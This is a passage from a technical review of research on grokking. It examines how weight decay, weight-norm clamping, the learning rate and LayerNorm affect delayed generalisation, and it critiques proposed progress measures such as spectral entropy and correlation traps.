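These results seem to conflict with the failure of the L1 penalty in Nanda's transformers. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the penalty concentrates the computation in a few units, whereas the rotation method needs it spread out. Prieto and colleagues point out that an L1 penalty pulls equally hard on every nonzero weight, while logit growth enlarges big weights the most, so the penalty can be too weak to stop that growth in deep networks or transformers with large weights. The penalty may instead have been too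 strong, since the theorem applies only to small penalties and the strengths used were 1 to 100. Nobody has yet varied the penalty strength in the same transformer to distinguish these explanations.

### Depth and noise

A deeper model may generalise without an explicit penalty. Notsawo and colleagues computed each number in the sparse list as a product of two or more weights. With small initial weights, gradient descent then recovered the list without regularisation, which the single-layer model could not do. Each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weights in its product, so numbers that are already large grow fastest and the rest stay near zero. Adding layers reduced the error and the number of measurements needed, but training took longer.

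Depth also changes which solutions weight decay favours. If a number a in the list is the product of two weights u and v, then

$$u^2 + v^2 \ge 2|a|,$$

with equality when u and v have the same size. Making the L2 norm of the weights as small as possible therefore makes the L1 norm of the list as small as possible. In line with this, Notsawo and colleagues found that deeper models with large initial weights did grok this task under weight decay, unlike the single-layer model. So a smaller L2 norm can mean a better solution in one architecture and a worse one in another, even when both can represent exactly the same functions.

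Noise can also move a network between solutions. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* studies the two-layer network with output Σ(u_k² − v_k²)x_k, trained with squared error and fresh random noise added to the label at every step. The network first reaches a solution that fits the training data exactly but predicts badly on new data. The noise then pushes it towards flatter solutions, and its test loss falls after a number of steps proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would therefore quadruple the delay, compared with doubling it under weight decay.

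### When is weight decay needed?

The first factor is the loss function. Under squared error, a network gains nothing by raising its outputs beyond their targets, so the logits don't grow without limit. This helps explain why shallow networks can grok without weight decay. However, Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalise in the same settings, whatever the output scale α. Squared error involves no softmax, so softmax collapse can't explain those failures, and the rounding account doesn't identify what else holds deeper networks back.

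Under cross-entropy, the need for weight decay depends heavily on numerical precision and on how easily the network can memorise. Fewer training pairs make memorisation easier, so collapse comes sooner. When Prieto and colleagues made memorisation harder by replacing the one-hot inputs with random 14-digit binary codes, training and test accuracy rose together without any regularisation. Weight decay is therefore most useful on small training sets with one-hot inputs, the same conditions researchers choose to produce a long delay.

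Nanda and colleagues' standard runs lasted 40,000 steps, far fewer than the division run of 2022 needed. Their network that failed to generalise without weight decay may therefore have been stuck for good, or it may have needed more time. To find out which, one would have to record the share of training examples whose gradient had rounded to zero. If that share was close to 100%, further training would probably have changed little unless a slingshot occurred. If it was low, the run may have ended too early.

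## What happens when the norm is held fixed?

Removing weight decay leaves the norm free to move, so it can't separate the effect of the norm from the other changes in the same run. A norm clamp is a more direct test because it keeps the norm constant while training continues to change the direction of the weights. If a clamped network groks, no change in the norm during the clamp can have signaled or triggered the jump. If networks clamped at different norms grok at different times, the level of the norm affects when they grok.

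The clamp also cancels weight decay. One AdamW step can be written as

$$(1-\eta\lambda)W - \eta u = (1-\eta\lambda)\left[W - \frac{\eta}{1-\eta\lambda}\,u\right].$$

The factor in front changes only the length of W, which the clamp then resets. The rest of the update is a step without weight decay, at a learning rate 0.1% higher than before if ηλ is 0.001. A clamped network therefore effectively trains without weight decay, whatever the value of λ.

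The same equation shows that AdamW's weight decay, when applied equally to all weights, doesn't by itself change their direction. It can influence generalisation only through the norm, so the norm may well be a cause in these experiments. But the equation doesn't show whether the norm has to fall or only has to be low enough.

### Low norms remove most of the delay

Liu and colleagues scaled the initial weights of the standard modular addition transformer to 0.8 times their usual size and held the norm there during training. In the one such run they plotted, training and test accuracy rose together, and the usual delay between them almost vanished. Holding the norm fixed prevented its usual rise and fall, so the run shows generalisation without norm decline, but it does not show grokking because the two accuracies rose together.

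*Omnigrok* also trained this transformer at fixed norms between 0.1 and 4 times the usual initial value, and the test loss was high at large norms. The paper treats this as one arm of the U, where solutions fit the training data but don't generalise. The later clamp experiments suggest that networks with large fixed norms may generalise eventually but take much longer. If so, the high test loss depends partly on how long the networks were trained.

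Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, also kept the norm roughly constant. They trained transformers with one attention block on addition modulo 117, using 20% of the pairs, for a million steps. They let the norm move freely in one set of runs and periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm in the other. The rescaled networks generalised quickly and consistently across random seeds, while the others did so only with strong weight decay. Liu and colleagues had estimated a critical training set size of about 25% from their own clamped transformers. Since the rescaled networks generalised with 20%, that estimate probably also depended on the length of the runs.

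Lyle and colleagues argue that the important variable is not the norm but the effective learning rate, which measures how far a training step turns the weights. Suppose that multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves a network's outputs unchanged. A step of a given length then turns long weights less than short ones, and the effective learning rate is

$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\|W\|^2}\ \text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad \tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\|W\|}\ \text{ for Adam}.$$

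Under Adam, doubling the norm has the same effect as halving the learning rate. On this account, weight decay helps because smaller weights change direction faster, and a higher learning rate should work just as well.

They tested this by changing the learning rate while the norm stayed constant. They trained networks at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps, and then raised it. Raising it to 0.01 made the networks grok soon afterwards, while raising it to 0.001 did not. The learning rate therefore has an effect even when the norm doesn't change. But the experiment with periodic rescaling can't show that the norm matters only through the effective learning rate, because holding the norm down also changes the effective learning rate.

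### A 10% higher norm doubles the wait

Truong and colleagues varied the norm and the learning rate separately. They trained their two-layer MLP on addition modulo 59 with 40% of the pairs and a weight decay of 1. Unclamped networks grokked at a norm of about 54.6. The researchers then clamped the norm at 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 and 1.30 times that value, with four learning rates and 16 random seeds per combination. The clamped and unclamped runs shared their initial weights and training data. These are the median grokking times in steps:

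| Held norm | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (0.85) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 (1.00) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (1.15) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (1.30) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

Every network grokked within 30,000 steps except a few at the highest norm, so grokking does not require a particular norm. Free networks have a norm of about 55 when they grok only because weight decay has brought it there by then.

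The level of the norm has a very large effect on the time, though. Writing ρ for the held norm divided by the usual norm at grokking, Truong and colleagues describe the delay as exponential:

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{\alpha\rho}, \qquad \alpha \approx 7.5.$$

Raising ρ by 0.1 multiplies the time by

$$e^{0.1\alpha} = e^{0.75} \approx 2.1,$$

so a norm 10% higher roughly doubles the wait. In a finer sweep with nine levels from 0.85 to 1.25, the exponent was 7.64, and all 16 networks grokked at each level.

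The repeated rescaling did not itself slow the networks down, because the runs at 1.00 were rescaled in the same way as the others and grokked at about the same time as unclamped networks. Those runs also trained without any effective weight decay, so removing it made no noticeable difference once the norm was at its usual level, as one would expect if weight decay works only through the norm.

The result holds for several task sizes, with exponents of 7.92, 7.56, 7.42 and 7.07 for moduli of 41, 53, 59 and 71. Truong and colleagues treat the differences as noise and fit one shared exponent of 7.49. The steady decline as the modulus grows could be a real trend, but it is small over the range they tested.

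The exponential form of the relationship is less certain. At a norm of 1.30, networks grokked sooner than the exponential formula predicts. For modulus 41 they took about 39,000 steps instead of the predicted 100,000, and for modulus 59 they took about 70% of the predicted time. Truong and colleagues call this saturation, but the four medians at the lowest learning rate fit a seventh power of the norm at least as well as an exponential (R² of 0.995 against 0.992). At the highest learning rate, the time grew by a factor of 2.1 between the first two norms and 6.4 between the next two, where an exponential would give equal factors. The choice of formula hardly matters near the usual norm, since a seventh power also makes the time nearly double for a 10% increase in the norm, but the two formulas give very different predictions at much higher norms.

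Nobody has derived the exponent from theory. A likely reason for such a steep rise is that larger weights produce larger logits, which leaves less training loss to drive further learning.

A low norm doesn't always help. For modulus 31, networks clamped at 0.85 times the usual norm memorised their training data but had not grokked when training ended, although their test accuracy was rising slowly. Truong and colleagues suggest that the generalising solution needs a minimum norm and that this clamp was below it.

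### Is the effective learning rate enough to explain this?

A higher norm lowers the effective learning rate, so the delays in the table might occur because each step turns the weights less. If so, combinations with a higher effective learning rate should grok sooner. Under Adam's formula, the effective learning rate is about five times as high at a norm of 71.0 and a learning rate of 0.008 as at a norm of 46.4 and a learning rate of 0.001. But the first combination took 16,893 steps to grok, about 11 times as long as the second.

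At the lowest learning rate, raising the norm by 53% lengthened the delay before grokking 19-fold. An eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm. The effective learning rate can therefore explain at most a small part of the norm's effect in this MLP.

The formula for the effective learning rate is exact only if scaling the weights leaves the outputs unchanged. Scaling does change the outputs of this MLP, where larger weights produce larger logits, and of the transformers that Lyle and colleagues rescaled successfully, which had no layer normalisation. In such networks the norm affects both how fast the weights change direction and what the network computes.

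The learning rate had a larger effect in free runs of the same MLP than in clamped runs. This would make sense if much of the benefit in free runs comes from faster weight decay, which the clamp cancels.

### Rescaling the weights once

Truong and colleagues also rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the usual norm at grokking, and then let the norm move again. The median grokking time varied by a factor of only 1.2. Shrinking just the embedding, the hidden layer or the output layer by 20% changed that time by about 3%. Networks that started with smaller weights and then trained freely did not grok any sooner. According to Truong and colleagues, a similar experiment by Rupa in image classifiers also had almost no effect, and the norm of the last hidden layer's features returned to its usual value from above or below.

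The simple account of a slow drift under weight decay also predicts a small effect, so these results don't show that the norm is irrelevant. With ηλ at 0.001, weight decay alone needs about 620 steps to bring the norm from 1.30 to 0.70 times a given value. These networks take roughly 4,000 steps to grok, so a head start of that size would shorten the time by about 15%, which is close to the variation in the experiment. Unlike a single push, which only shortens the drift a little, a clamp changes the conditions throughout training.

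### Could weak weight decay produce the same delays?

Holding the norm low might simply act as stronger regularisation. To check, Truong and colleagues trained unclamped networks with weight decay from 1 to 8 and plotted each network's norm at grokking against its grokking time. The networks clamped at low norms fell on the same curve, so the researchers don't claim that a low clamp does anything that stronger weight decay wouldn't.

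The networks clamped at high norms lay beyond the end of the curve. Truong and colleagues conclude that no weight decay setting can reproduce such slow, high-norm runs, but their comparison doesn't support this because it left out every setting below 1. Their free networks with a weight decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same as the clamp at 1.15. If the grokking time is inversely proportional to weight decay, those networks would need about 13,600 steps (4,077/0.3), close to the 13,426 that the clamped networks needed.

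This is only an estimate, since they don't report the grokking time at 0.3. If it is right, the high clamps lie on the same curve as the low ones, which would strengthen the case that the norm is a cause. Only the free networks trained with effective weight decay, so if clamped and free networks with equal norms grok at the same time, the weight decay setting matters only because of the norm it produces.

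It would also change the comparison with sparse parity, where the clamped networks fell on the weight decay curve at both high and low norms. Truong and colleagues treat this as a difference from modular addition. They suggest that sparse parity has generalising solutions at many norms, whereas modular addition has them at essentially one. The two tasks may be more alike than they suggest, and unclamped runs on modular addition with weight decay below 1 would settle the question.

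### Did the clamp itself lower the norm?

The clamped networks seem to show that grokking doesn't need a falling norm, but that depends on when the clamp started. Truong and colleagues describe the timing in two ways. Their summary says they held the norm "throughout training", while their description of the experiment says the clamp started at a fixed step after memorisation and before grokking.

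If the clamp was on from the first step, the norm never fell. A rough calculation from the layer sizes puts the starting norm at about 20 at most under the paper's initialisation. All four clamps would therefore have at least doubled the norm at the start and then held it there. Grokking under those conditions would be a clear counterexample to the claim that the norm must fall.

If the clamp started after memorisation, it probably lowered the norm itself. When an unclamped network finishes memorising, its norm is still well above its later value. In the MLPs of *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, the norm at generalisation was typically 0.42 times the norm at memorisation. With the same ratio here, the norm at memorisation would be about 130. Even the highest clamp, at 71, would have cut that almost in half in one step, so all the networks would have grokked after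 a sharp drop in their norm.

The experiment would still be informative, because the norm stayed constant after that drop while the networks took up to 28,000 more steps to generalise. Only the direction of the weights, and any biases, could change during that time. The delayed generalisation therefore can't have depended on a slow fall in the norm, and someone watching the norm would have had no warning of the jump. But the experiment couldn't show that these networks would have grokked if their norm had never fallen. We could tell which reading is right from the norm at memorisation in each clamped run, which should be in the training records that Truong and colleagues say they have released.

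Liu and colleagues' and Lyle and colleagues' results are less ambiguous about the total fall. Liu and colleagues held the norm constant from the start, so it could not fall from an earlier peak. Lyle and colleagues rescaled the weights only periodically, so the norm could rise a little and then drop back, but it never had to go below its initial value. But neither experiment shows a long delay followed by a jump, because holding the norm low removed most of the delay.

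### Why an earlier test found no grokking at all

An experiment from the same group, published a few weeks before the clamp study, seems to contradict it. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, the researchers intervened on six networks at the memorisation time, either freezing the norm or removing weight decay. None of the six grokked, while all three ordinary networks did. The paper concludes that the fall in the norm is necessary for grokking.

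The later results suggest that what looked like a permanent failure to grok may have been a very long delay. In the earlier paper's main setup, the squared norm after grokking was about 4% of its value at memorisation. Freezing the norm at memorisation therefore held it at about five times its usual final level, far above anything in the clamp study. Even at twice the usual norm at grokking, the MLP's exponential formula would make the wait about 1,800 times longer, and the seventh power would make it 128 times longer. Starting from 4,077 steps, the wait would be about 7 million steps under the first and about 520,000 under the second. The frozen networks were transformers, so these numbers are only a guide.

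In an earlier report, Truong and colleagues mistakenly concluded that a high norm prevented grokking, because at the lowest learning rate no network clamped at 1.30 times the usual norm had grokked by step 20,000. With 10,000 more steps, at least 12 of the 16 networks grokked.

The frozen networks also differed in how far their weights had turned. According to *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, a network has to reduce its norm and turn its weights by a certain angle before it can generalise. Using measurements from modulus 89, the paper predicted an angle of 47.2° for modulus 97, and observed 47.8°. In the frozen networks the angle stayed near 12°. This could simply be explained by a lower effective learning rate, since at five times the norm each Adam step turns the weights only a fifth as far. Showing that the networks were stuck, and not just slow, would require raising the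 learning rate while keeping the norm frozen.

Truong and colleagues had supported their earlier necessity theorem with 15 runs on sparse parity, in which the norm rose by 28–40% after memorisation and generalisation was not delayed. Those runs are compatible with the theorem, but also with many other explanations, including that the task was easy enough to learn at once. The clamp results are harder to reconcile with necessity. In the clamp study, the group concludes that the norm determines when a network groks and that no single norm is required.

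### Which norm matters in a network with LayerNorm?

LayerNorm cancels changes in the scale of the weights before it, so in runs without clamping, only the norm of the output matrix was steady at grokking. That makes it the better quantity to watch, but changing it has only a limited effect on the timing. When Truong and colleagues clamped it above its usual value, grokking took at most about twice as long, and clamping an earlier part of the network had a similar effect.

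They then removed LayerNorm from the same kind of transformer and clamped its total norm, with 16 seeds per level:

| Held norm | Relative to usual norm at grokking | Median grokking time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 31.4 | 0.85 | 718 |
| 36.9 | 1.00 | 6,608 |
| 42.4 | 1.15 | 73,966 |
| 44.3 | 1.20 | 99,920 |

The effect was even stronger than in the MLP, with an exponent of about 15.5, so a 10% higher norm made the wait nearly five times as long. The first row also fits the *Omnigrok* result, since holding the norm only 15% below its usual level removed most of the delay. At 1.15 times the usual norm, the network had appeared to fail when training stopped at 30,000 steps.

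When Lyle and colleagues added LayerNorm to their transformer and repeated the periodic rescaling, the networks failed to generalise at all. They attribute this to the attention block, which sets how much each position in the input draws on the others. LayerNorm made the inputs to this block much larger than usual, so the network concentrated almost all its attention on single positions, which makes training difficult. Without the rescaling, a network can spread its attention more evenly by shrinking the weights that compute it, but the rescaling prevented this.

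Lyle and colleagues solved the problem by applying weight decay to LayerNorm's own adjustable scale parameters. The networks then generalised, even though the rest of the weights stayed at a fixed norm. In this setup, the scale of the inputs to one part of the network did have to shrink, but a plot of the total norm could easily have missed it.

A network's design can also fix its scale. Truong and colleagues describe an experiment by Yıldırım (2026), who forced a transformer's activations to a constant length and fixed the scale of its output layer. Without weight decay, this network learned addition modulo 113 with no memorisation plateau. The same constraints did not speed up learning to combine permutations of five objects. Because the design constrains activations more than weights, the experiment tests the effect of output scale rather than total weight norm.

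Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers with LayerNorm and eight attention heads per layer on arithmetic modulo 97. The heads behaved more and more alike as the network grokked, then diverged afterward while accuracy stayed high. Resetting heads to new random weights changed how far they diverged in ten matched pairs of runs, but limiting the weight norm by a matched amount did not.

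Truong and colleagues cite this as consistent with their finding that LayerNorm weakens the effect of the total norm. The support is weak because Verma measured differences between attention heads, not grokking time. A limit on the norm could leave those differences unchanged and still change when a network groks.

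## Do other measurements signal grokking better?

In the clamp experiments, the weight norm stayed constant for thousands of steps while the networks moved towards generalisation, so it could not have measured their progress. Researchers have proposed other measures, calculated from a network's outputs, hidden layers or weights. A good signal of grokking would change close to the jump in test accuracy, but early enough to give some warning, and would show no such change in networks that never generalise.

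### Measures that change at the jump

Tan and Huang designed two measures to follow the jump more closely than the norm does. Both begin by adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs. For each noisy input, they rescale the network's output to length 1. They then take the inner product of every pair of outputs, which gives a table G showing which of the n examples the network treats alike. The perturbed entropy is

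$$H(G) = -\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\frac{G}{n}\log\frac{G}{n}\right).$$

On MNIST, where the output has ten entries, this measurement is 0 if all the outputs point the same way. It reaches its maximum of log 10, about 2.3, if the outputs form ten equal groups at right angles to each other.

The perturbed mutual information compares the network's first layer with its final output. With one table for each,

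$$I(G_1;G_2) = H(G_1) + H(G_2) - H(G_1 \odot G_2),$$

where ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry. It is large when both layers sort the examples into many groups and the two groupings agree.

Both measures changed sharply as test accuracy rose, so they do better than the norm on the first test. But the evidence is one plotted run each on MNIST and modular addition. The choice of layers also matters. When Tan and Huang compared the output with the correct labels instead of the first layer, the measure followed the jump in accuracy less closely on MNIST.

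Both measures need only training data, so someone with no test set could use them to detect a jump. Tan and Huang try to predict a jump from how much noise changes each measure before training accuracy reaches 100%. They suggest that a network will grok if this difference is very small or falls sharply. Few outcomes would count against this rule, and Tan and Huang describe no network that failed to grok.

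They also prove that the difference in entropy must be small if noise barely moves the outputs. They bound the difference by eight times the sum of these movements over all the examples. For a batch of 200 MNIST images, this bound is below 2.3, the largest difference possible, only if noise moves the outputs by less than about 0.0014 on average. The theorem also doesn't show that a small difference leads to grokking.

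### How much warning does spectral entropy give?

In April 2026, the group that later ran the clamp experiments proposed a different kind of entropy. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* measures how evenly a network spreads its activity over the d dimensions of the layer just before the output. The researchers run a fixed set of 512 training examples through the network and find the layer's main directions of variation. If p_k is the share of the total variance along direction k, the normalised spectral entropy is

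$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k \log p_k}{\log d}.$$

It is 1 if the variance is equal in every direction and 0 if it all lies along one.

They trained ten one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the pairs and a weight decay of 1. The networks grokked at step 14,360 on average, by which time their entropy had fallen from about 0.78 at the start to 0.609. In 128 dimensions, this is like going from 44 equally active directions to 19.

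Some networks grokked while their entropy was still above 0.609, although the paper treats that value as a threshold that every network crossed before it generalised. It is the average entropy at the grokking time, and the individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. In a repeat with five new runs, three grokked while still above 0.609.

The reported lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which dates the collapse to the first time entropy drops by more than 0.05 within five consecutive measurements. By this rule, the entropy collapsed before grokking in all ten runs, with a lead of about 7% of the average grokking time. On a task of combining permutations of five objects, it collapsed before grokking in only five of ten runs.

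The researchers also compared how well different measures predicted the number of steps left before grokking. They fitted the same kind of curve to each, using 1,436 checkpoints (saved states of a network) from before the jump:

| Measure at the checkpoint | R² |
|---|---|
| Distance of the entropy from 0.609 | 0.507 |
| Entropy | 0.379 |
| Weight norm | 0.074 |
| 1 minus training accuracy | −0.074 |
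| Speed of change of the entropy | −0.119 |
| Speed of change of the norm | −0.164 |

An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and a negative R² is worse than always guessing the average. The norm predicted poorly, but the comparison favours the entropy gap, which uses a reference value (0.609) taken from the moment of grokking in the same runs, while the norm had no such value. When entropy is used without its reference value, its lead over the norm is smaller but still large.

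The comparison also leaves out the simplest predictor, the number of steps already trained. The confidence interval for the average grokking time implies that individual times had a standard deviation of about 4,000 steps. By a rough calculation, a straight-line forecast from elapsed steps alone would have an R² between 0.3 and 0.5. The entropy falls steadily during training, so much of its apparent predictive power could come from its correlation with elapsed steps.

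The paper's main forecasting figures have a similar weakness. Its average error of about 4% applies just before grokking, when a forecast of "now" would be nearly perfect. The paper also reports an average warning of 12,370 steps, counted from the first forecast within 20% of the true grokking time. But at the starting entropy of 0.78, the fitted formula gives about 13,300 steps for every network. This is close to the average grokking time, so it will be roughly right for typical runs, but an observer couldn't tell which runs those were. The paper gives an uncertainty of about 6,000 steps either way for a single run.

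### Can entropy matter if the norm sets the timescale?

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* concludes that falling entropy, not the norm, mainly drives generalisation. The same group later concluded from its clamp experiments that the norm sets the timescale, with the delay roughly doubling for each 10% increase in the norm.

Part of the case for entropy is that some checkpoints had nearly the same norm but very different entropies and test accuracies. These checkpoints and the clamp experiments both show that the current norm doesn't determine test accuracy. The norm could still control how fast grokking happens without showing how far it has progressed.

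The stronger evidence comes from an intervention that replaced 10% of each example's hidden representation with that of another example in the batch at each training step. This delayed grokking by an average of about 5,000 steps in ten runs (p = 0.044). In another 30 runs, the researchers kept the mixing but also rescaled the weights so that the norm followed the same path as in normal training. Of these networks, 28 grokked, on average 8,304 steps later than networks trained normally.

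This control rules out a change in the norm as the reason for the delay. But it never compares different norms, so it can't show that the norm has no effect of its own. Nor does it isolate entropy. If the two examples in each mixture are unrelated, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82,$$

which leaves the shares p_k, and therefore the entropy, unchanged. Any effect on entropy has to come from how the network learns afterwards. Mixing also gives the output layer a partly wrong representation of every example, which could slow learning for other reasons. The researchers acknowledge that such side effects could explain the delay. They also describe the mixing as keeping the entropy above the threshold, yet all ten networks in the first version grokked. If that description is right, crossing the threshold isn't necessary.

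The two findings are compatible if the norm affects how fast the representation becomes organised and the entropy measures how organised it is. The clamp results contradict the claim that entropy rather than the norm drives the delay. One could test the combined account by recording the entropy in clamped networks. At higher norms, the entropy should fall more slowly but reach about the same value by the time the network groks.

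In the entropy runs, the norm rose and then levelled off before grokking, despite a weight decay of 1, so a rule based on a falling norm would have given no warning. In the group's earlier delay-law experiments, which used the same task, weight decay and learning rate, the norm fell by about two thirds between memorisation and the end of grokking. Those networks trained on half of the pairs instead of 20%, but it is unclear whether that explains the difference.

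### A plateau with almost no early signs

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested how a network responds to a small, temporary change in weight decay at different points before it generalises. They saved the full training state every 25 epochs and started ten copies from each checkpoint. In each copy, they raised or lowered weight decay by 0.05 to 0.25 for 500 epochs, then restored it and continued training. They measured the response as the number of epochs by which the copy generalised earlier or later than the original network.

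They did this for 70 networks on three tasks, using almost 240,000 copies in all. The main task was to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. Early in the plateau, the responses had no consistent order. Later, larger increases in weight decay made the network generalise sooner, and larger decreases made it generalise later. In the main example, this order appeared while test accuracy was still at chance, roughly 4,000 epochs before it reached 90%.

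Meanwhile, the norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation for most of the plateau, because weight decay and the loss gradient nearly cancelled each other. It began a sustained fall only when the test loss started to improve, so it gave almost no warning on this task. On sparse parity and modular addition, the norm fell more clearly late in training.

The pushes may have changed the norm, even though it was flat in the original network. With the learning rate of 0.001, an extra weight decay of 0.25 for 500 epochs would shrink the weights by about 12% if nothing opposed it. The experiment shows that timing can become sensitive to weight decay before the norm visibly falls, but it doesn't separate the effect of weight decay from that of the norm.

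Later pushes mainly changed *when* a network generalised, rather than which solution it reached. To check this, Lin and Wang took each copy and its original at the point where both reached 95% test accuracy, and measured the test loss along a straight line between their weights. The loss often rose to a high barrier after early pushes, but the barrier nearly disappeared after late ones, even though these still changed the timing. This is consistent with the network drifting slowly along a connected set of solutions.

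In four runs of the even-or-odd task, they also tried measures that need only a single checkpoint. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' transformer it had started to fall thousands of epochs before the jump. Excluded loss rose again only near the jump. The distance of the weights from their starting point levelled off early. The pattern for the correct rule was almost absent from the last hidden layer until the jump. The amount of warning therefore depends on the task, even for measures built around the known solution.

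The response to weight decay did change early, but it is hard to use as a forecast because an observer learns each response only after the copies have generalised, when there is nothing left to predict. It is better suited to explaining a finished run than to monitoring one in progress.

### Networks that never generalise

Spectral entropy can fall without grokking, just as the norm can. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* includes an MLP trained on addition modulo 41. The MLP's entropy dropped from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold for grokking, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps.

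The researchers attribute the failure to the architecture, which they say does not favour the wave-like features that solve the task. But their later clamp study includes MLPs that grokked addition modulo 41, so this can't be a limitation of MLPs in general. The failed network differed in that its main directions of variation never matched waves over the possible sums, with the correlation peaking at 0.052. In the transformers that grokked modulo 97, a similar score rose from 0.115 to about 0.62. Such a score may give fewer false alarms than entropy, but calculating it requires knowing what the solution looks like.

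An earlier proposal was to measure synergy, the information that a group of units carries jointly but not separately. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured it both in networks that grokked and in networks that did not. They sorted the 250 hidden units of a small network into ten clusters and searched every combination of clusters for the most synergistic one. On addition modulo 97, with five seeds per setting, networks with a weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had an early peak in synergy and later grokked. Those with a weight decay of 10 or 50 had lower synergy and did not grok.

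This is the right kind of comparison, but the failed runs used extreme weight decay. The learning rate was 0.03, so in PyTorch's AdamW a weight decay of 10 removes 30% of every weight at each step. At 50, each step reverses the sign of every weight and halves its size, before the loss gradient has any effect. Such networks would probably struggle to fit even their training data, which would be clear from training accuracy alone. A harder test would use networks that memorise but fail to generalise. Clauw and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and call for more models and statistical tests.

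Lin and Wang's screening runs could provide that test. They trained 1,000 networks on the even-or-odd task, and only 177 ended with a test accuracy of at least 95%. Of those, 105 also had a long plateau and a sharp jump, and Lin and Wang analysed the first 30. If many of the 823 networks that ended below 95% memorised their training data, comparing them with the successful ones would show how often the norm, the entropy or any other measure gives a false alarm.

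### When a network stops generalising

A signal of generalisation should also change if a network groks and later loses its accuracy. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) found that the weight norm of the MNIST network trained without weight decay rose while test accuracy climbed and kept rising as accuracy later fell to about 50%, so the direction of the norm did not reveal the collapse.

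Their alternative is the spectral exponent α, which they calculate separately for each layer's weight matrix W. They take the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, divided by the number of rows, and fit the upper end of their distribution with

$$\rho(\lambda) \sim \lambda^{-\alpha}.$$

A smaller α means that very large eigenvalues are more common. According to the theory they use, a layer generalises best when α is near 2 and overfits when it is lower. The average α for the first two layers was 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 at peak accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse, so α, unlike the norm, distinguished the three stages.

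The 2025 paper presents the fall below 2 as an early warning of the collapse. In their 2026 paper, Prakash and Martin place it just after the main drop in accuracy and treat the exponent as a secondary signal. They also extended the experiment to a transformer on addition modulo 113, where the exponent moved the other way after the peak:

| Stage | Test accuracy | Average exponent | Average number of traps per layer |
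|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 40% | 4.10 | 0 |
| After grokking | 97% | 2.02 | 0 |
| After the collapse | 68% | 3.89 | 4.88 |

The exponent was close to 2 when the transformer generalised well, but it was nearly the same before grokking as after the collapse. On this task it could show that the network was not generalising well, but not whether it had yet to grok or had already collapsed. Both networks kept much of what they had learned, although the paper's abstract describes accuracy as falling back to chance, which is below 1% here and about 10% on MNIST.

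The last column shows the 2026 paper's preferred signal, "correlation traps". To find them, the researchers shuffle the entries of a weight matrix and look for eigenvalues much larger than a random matrix would have. Shuffling destroys any pattern in how the weights are arranged, so an eigenvalue that still stands out usually means a few individual weights have become very large in magnitude. In the MNIST network's first layer, one weight reached about −14.8.

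Traps distinguish the collapse from the earlier stages on both tasks, and counting them requires no test data. It is less clear whether they appear early enough to warn of the collapse. The 2025 paper's table lists one trap in each of the first two MNIST layers at peak accuracy, but the 2026 paper lists none until the collapse. Traps also appeared in the MNIST network with a weight decay of 0.01, two in the first layer and one in the second, although its test accuracy fell only slightly. None appeared as the networks first began to generalise, so traps can't be used to predict grokking itself.
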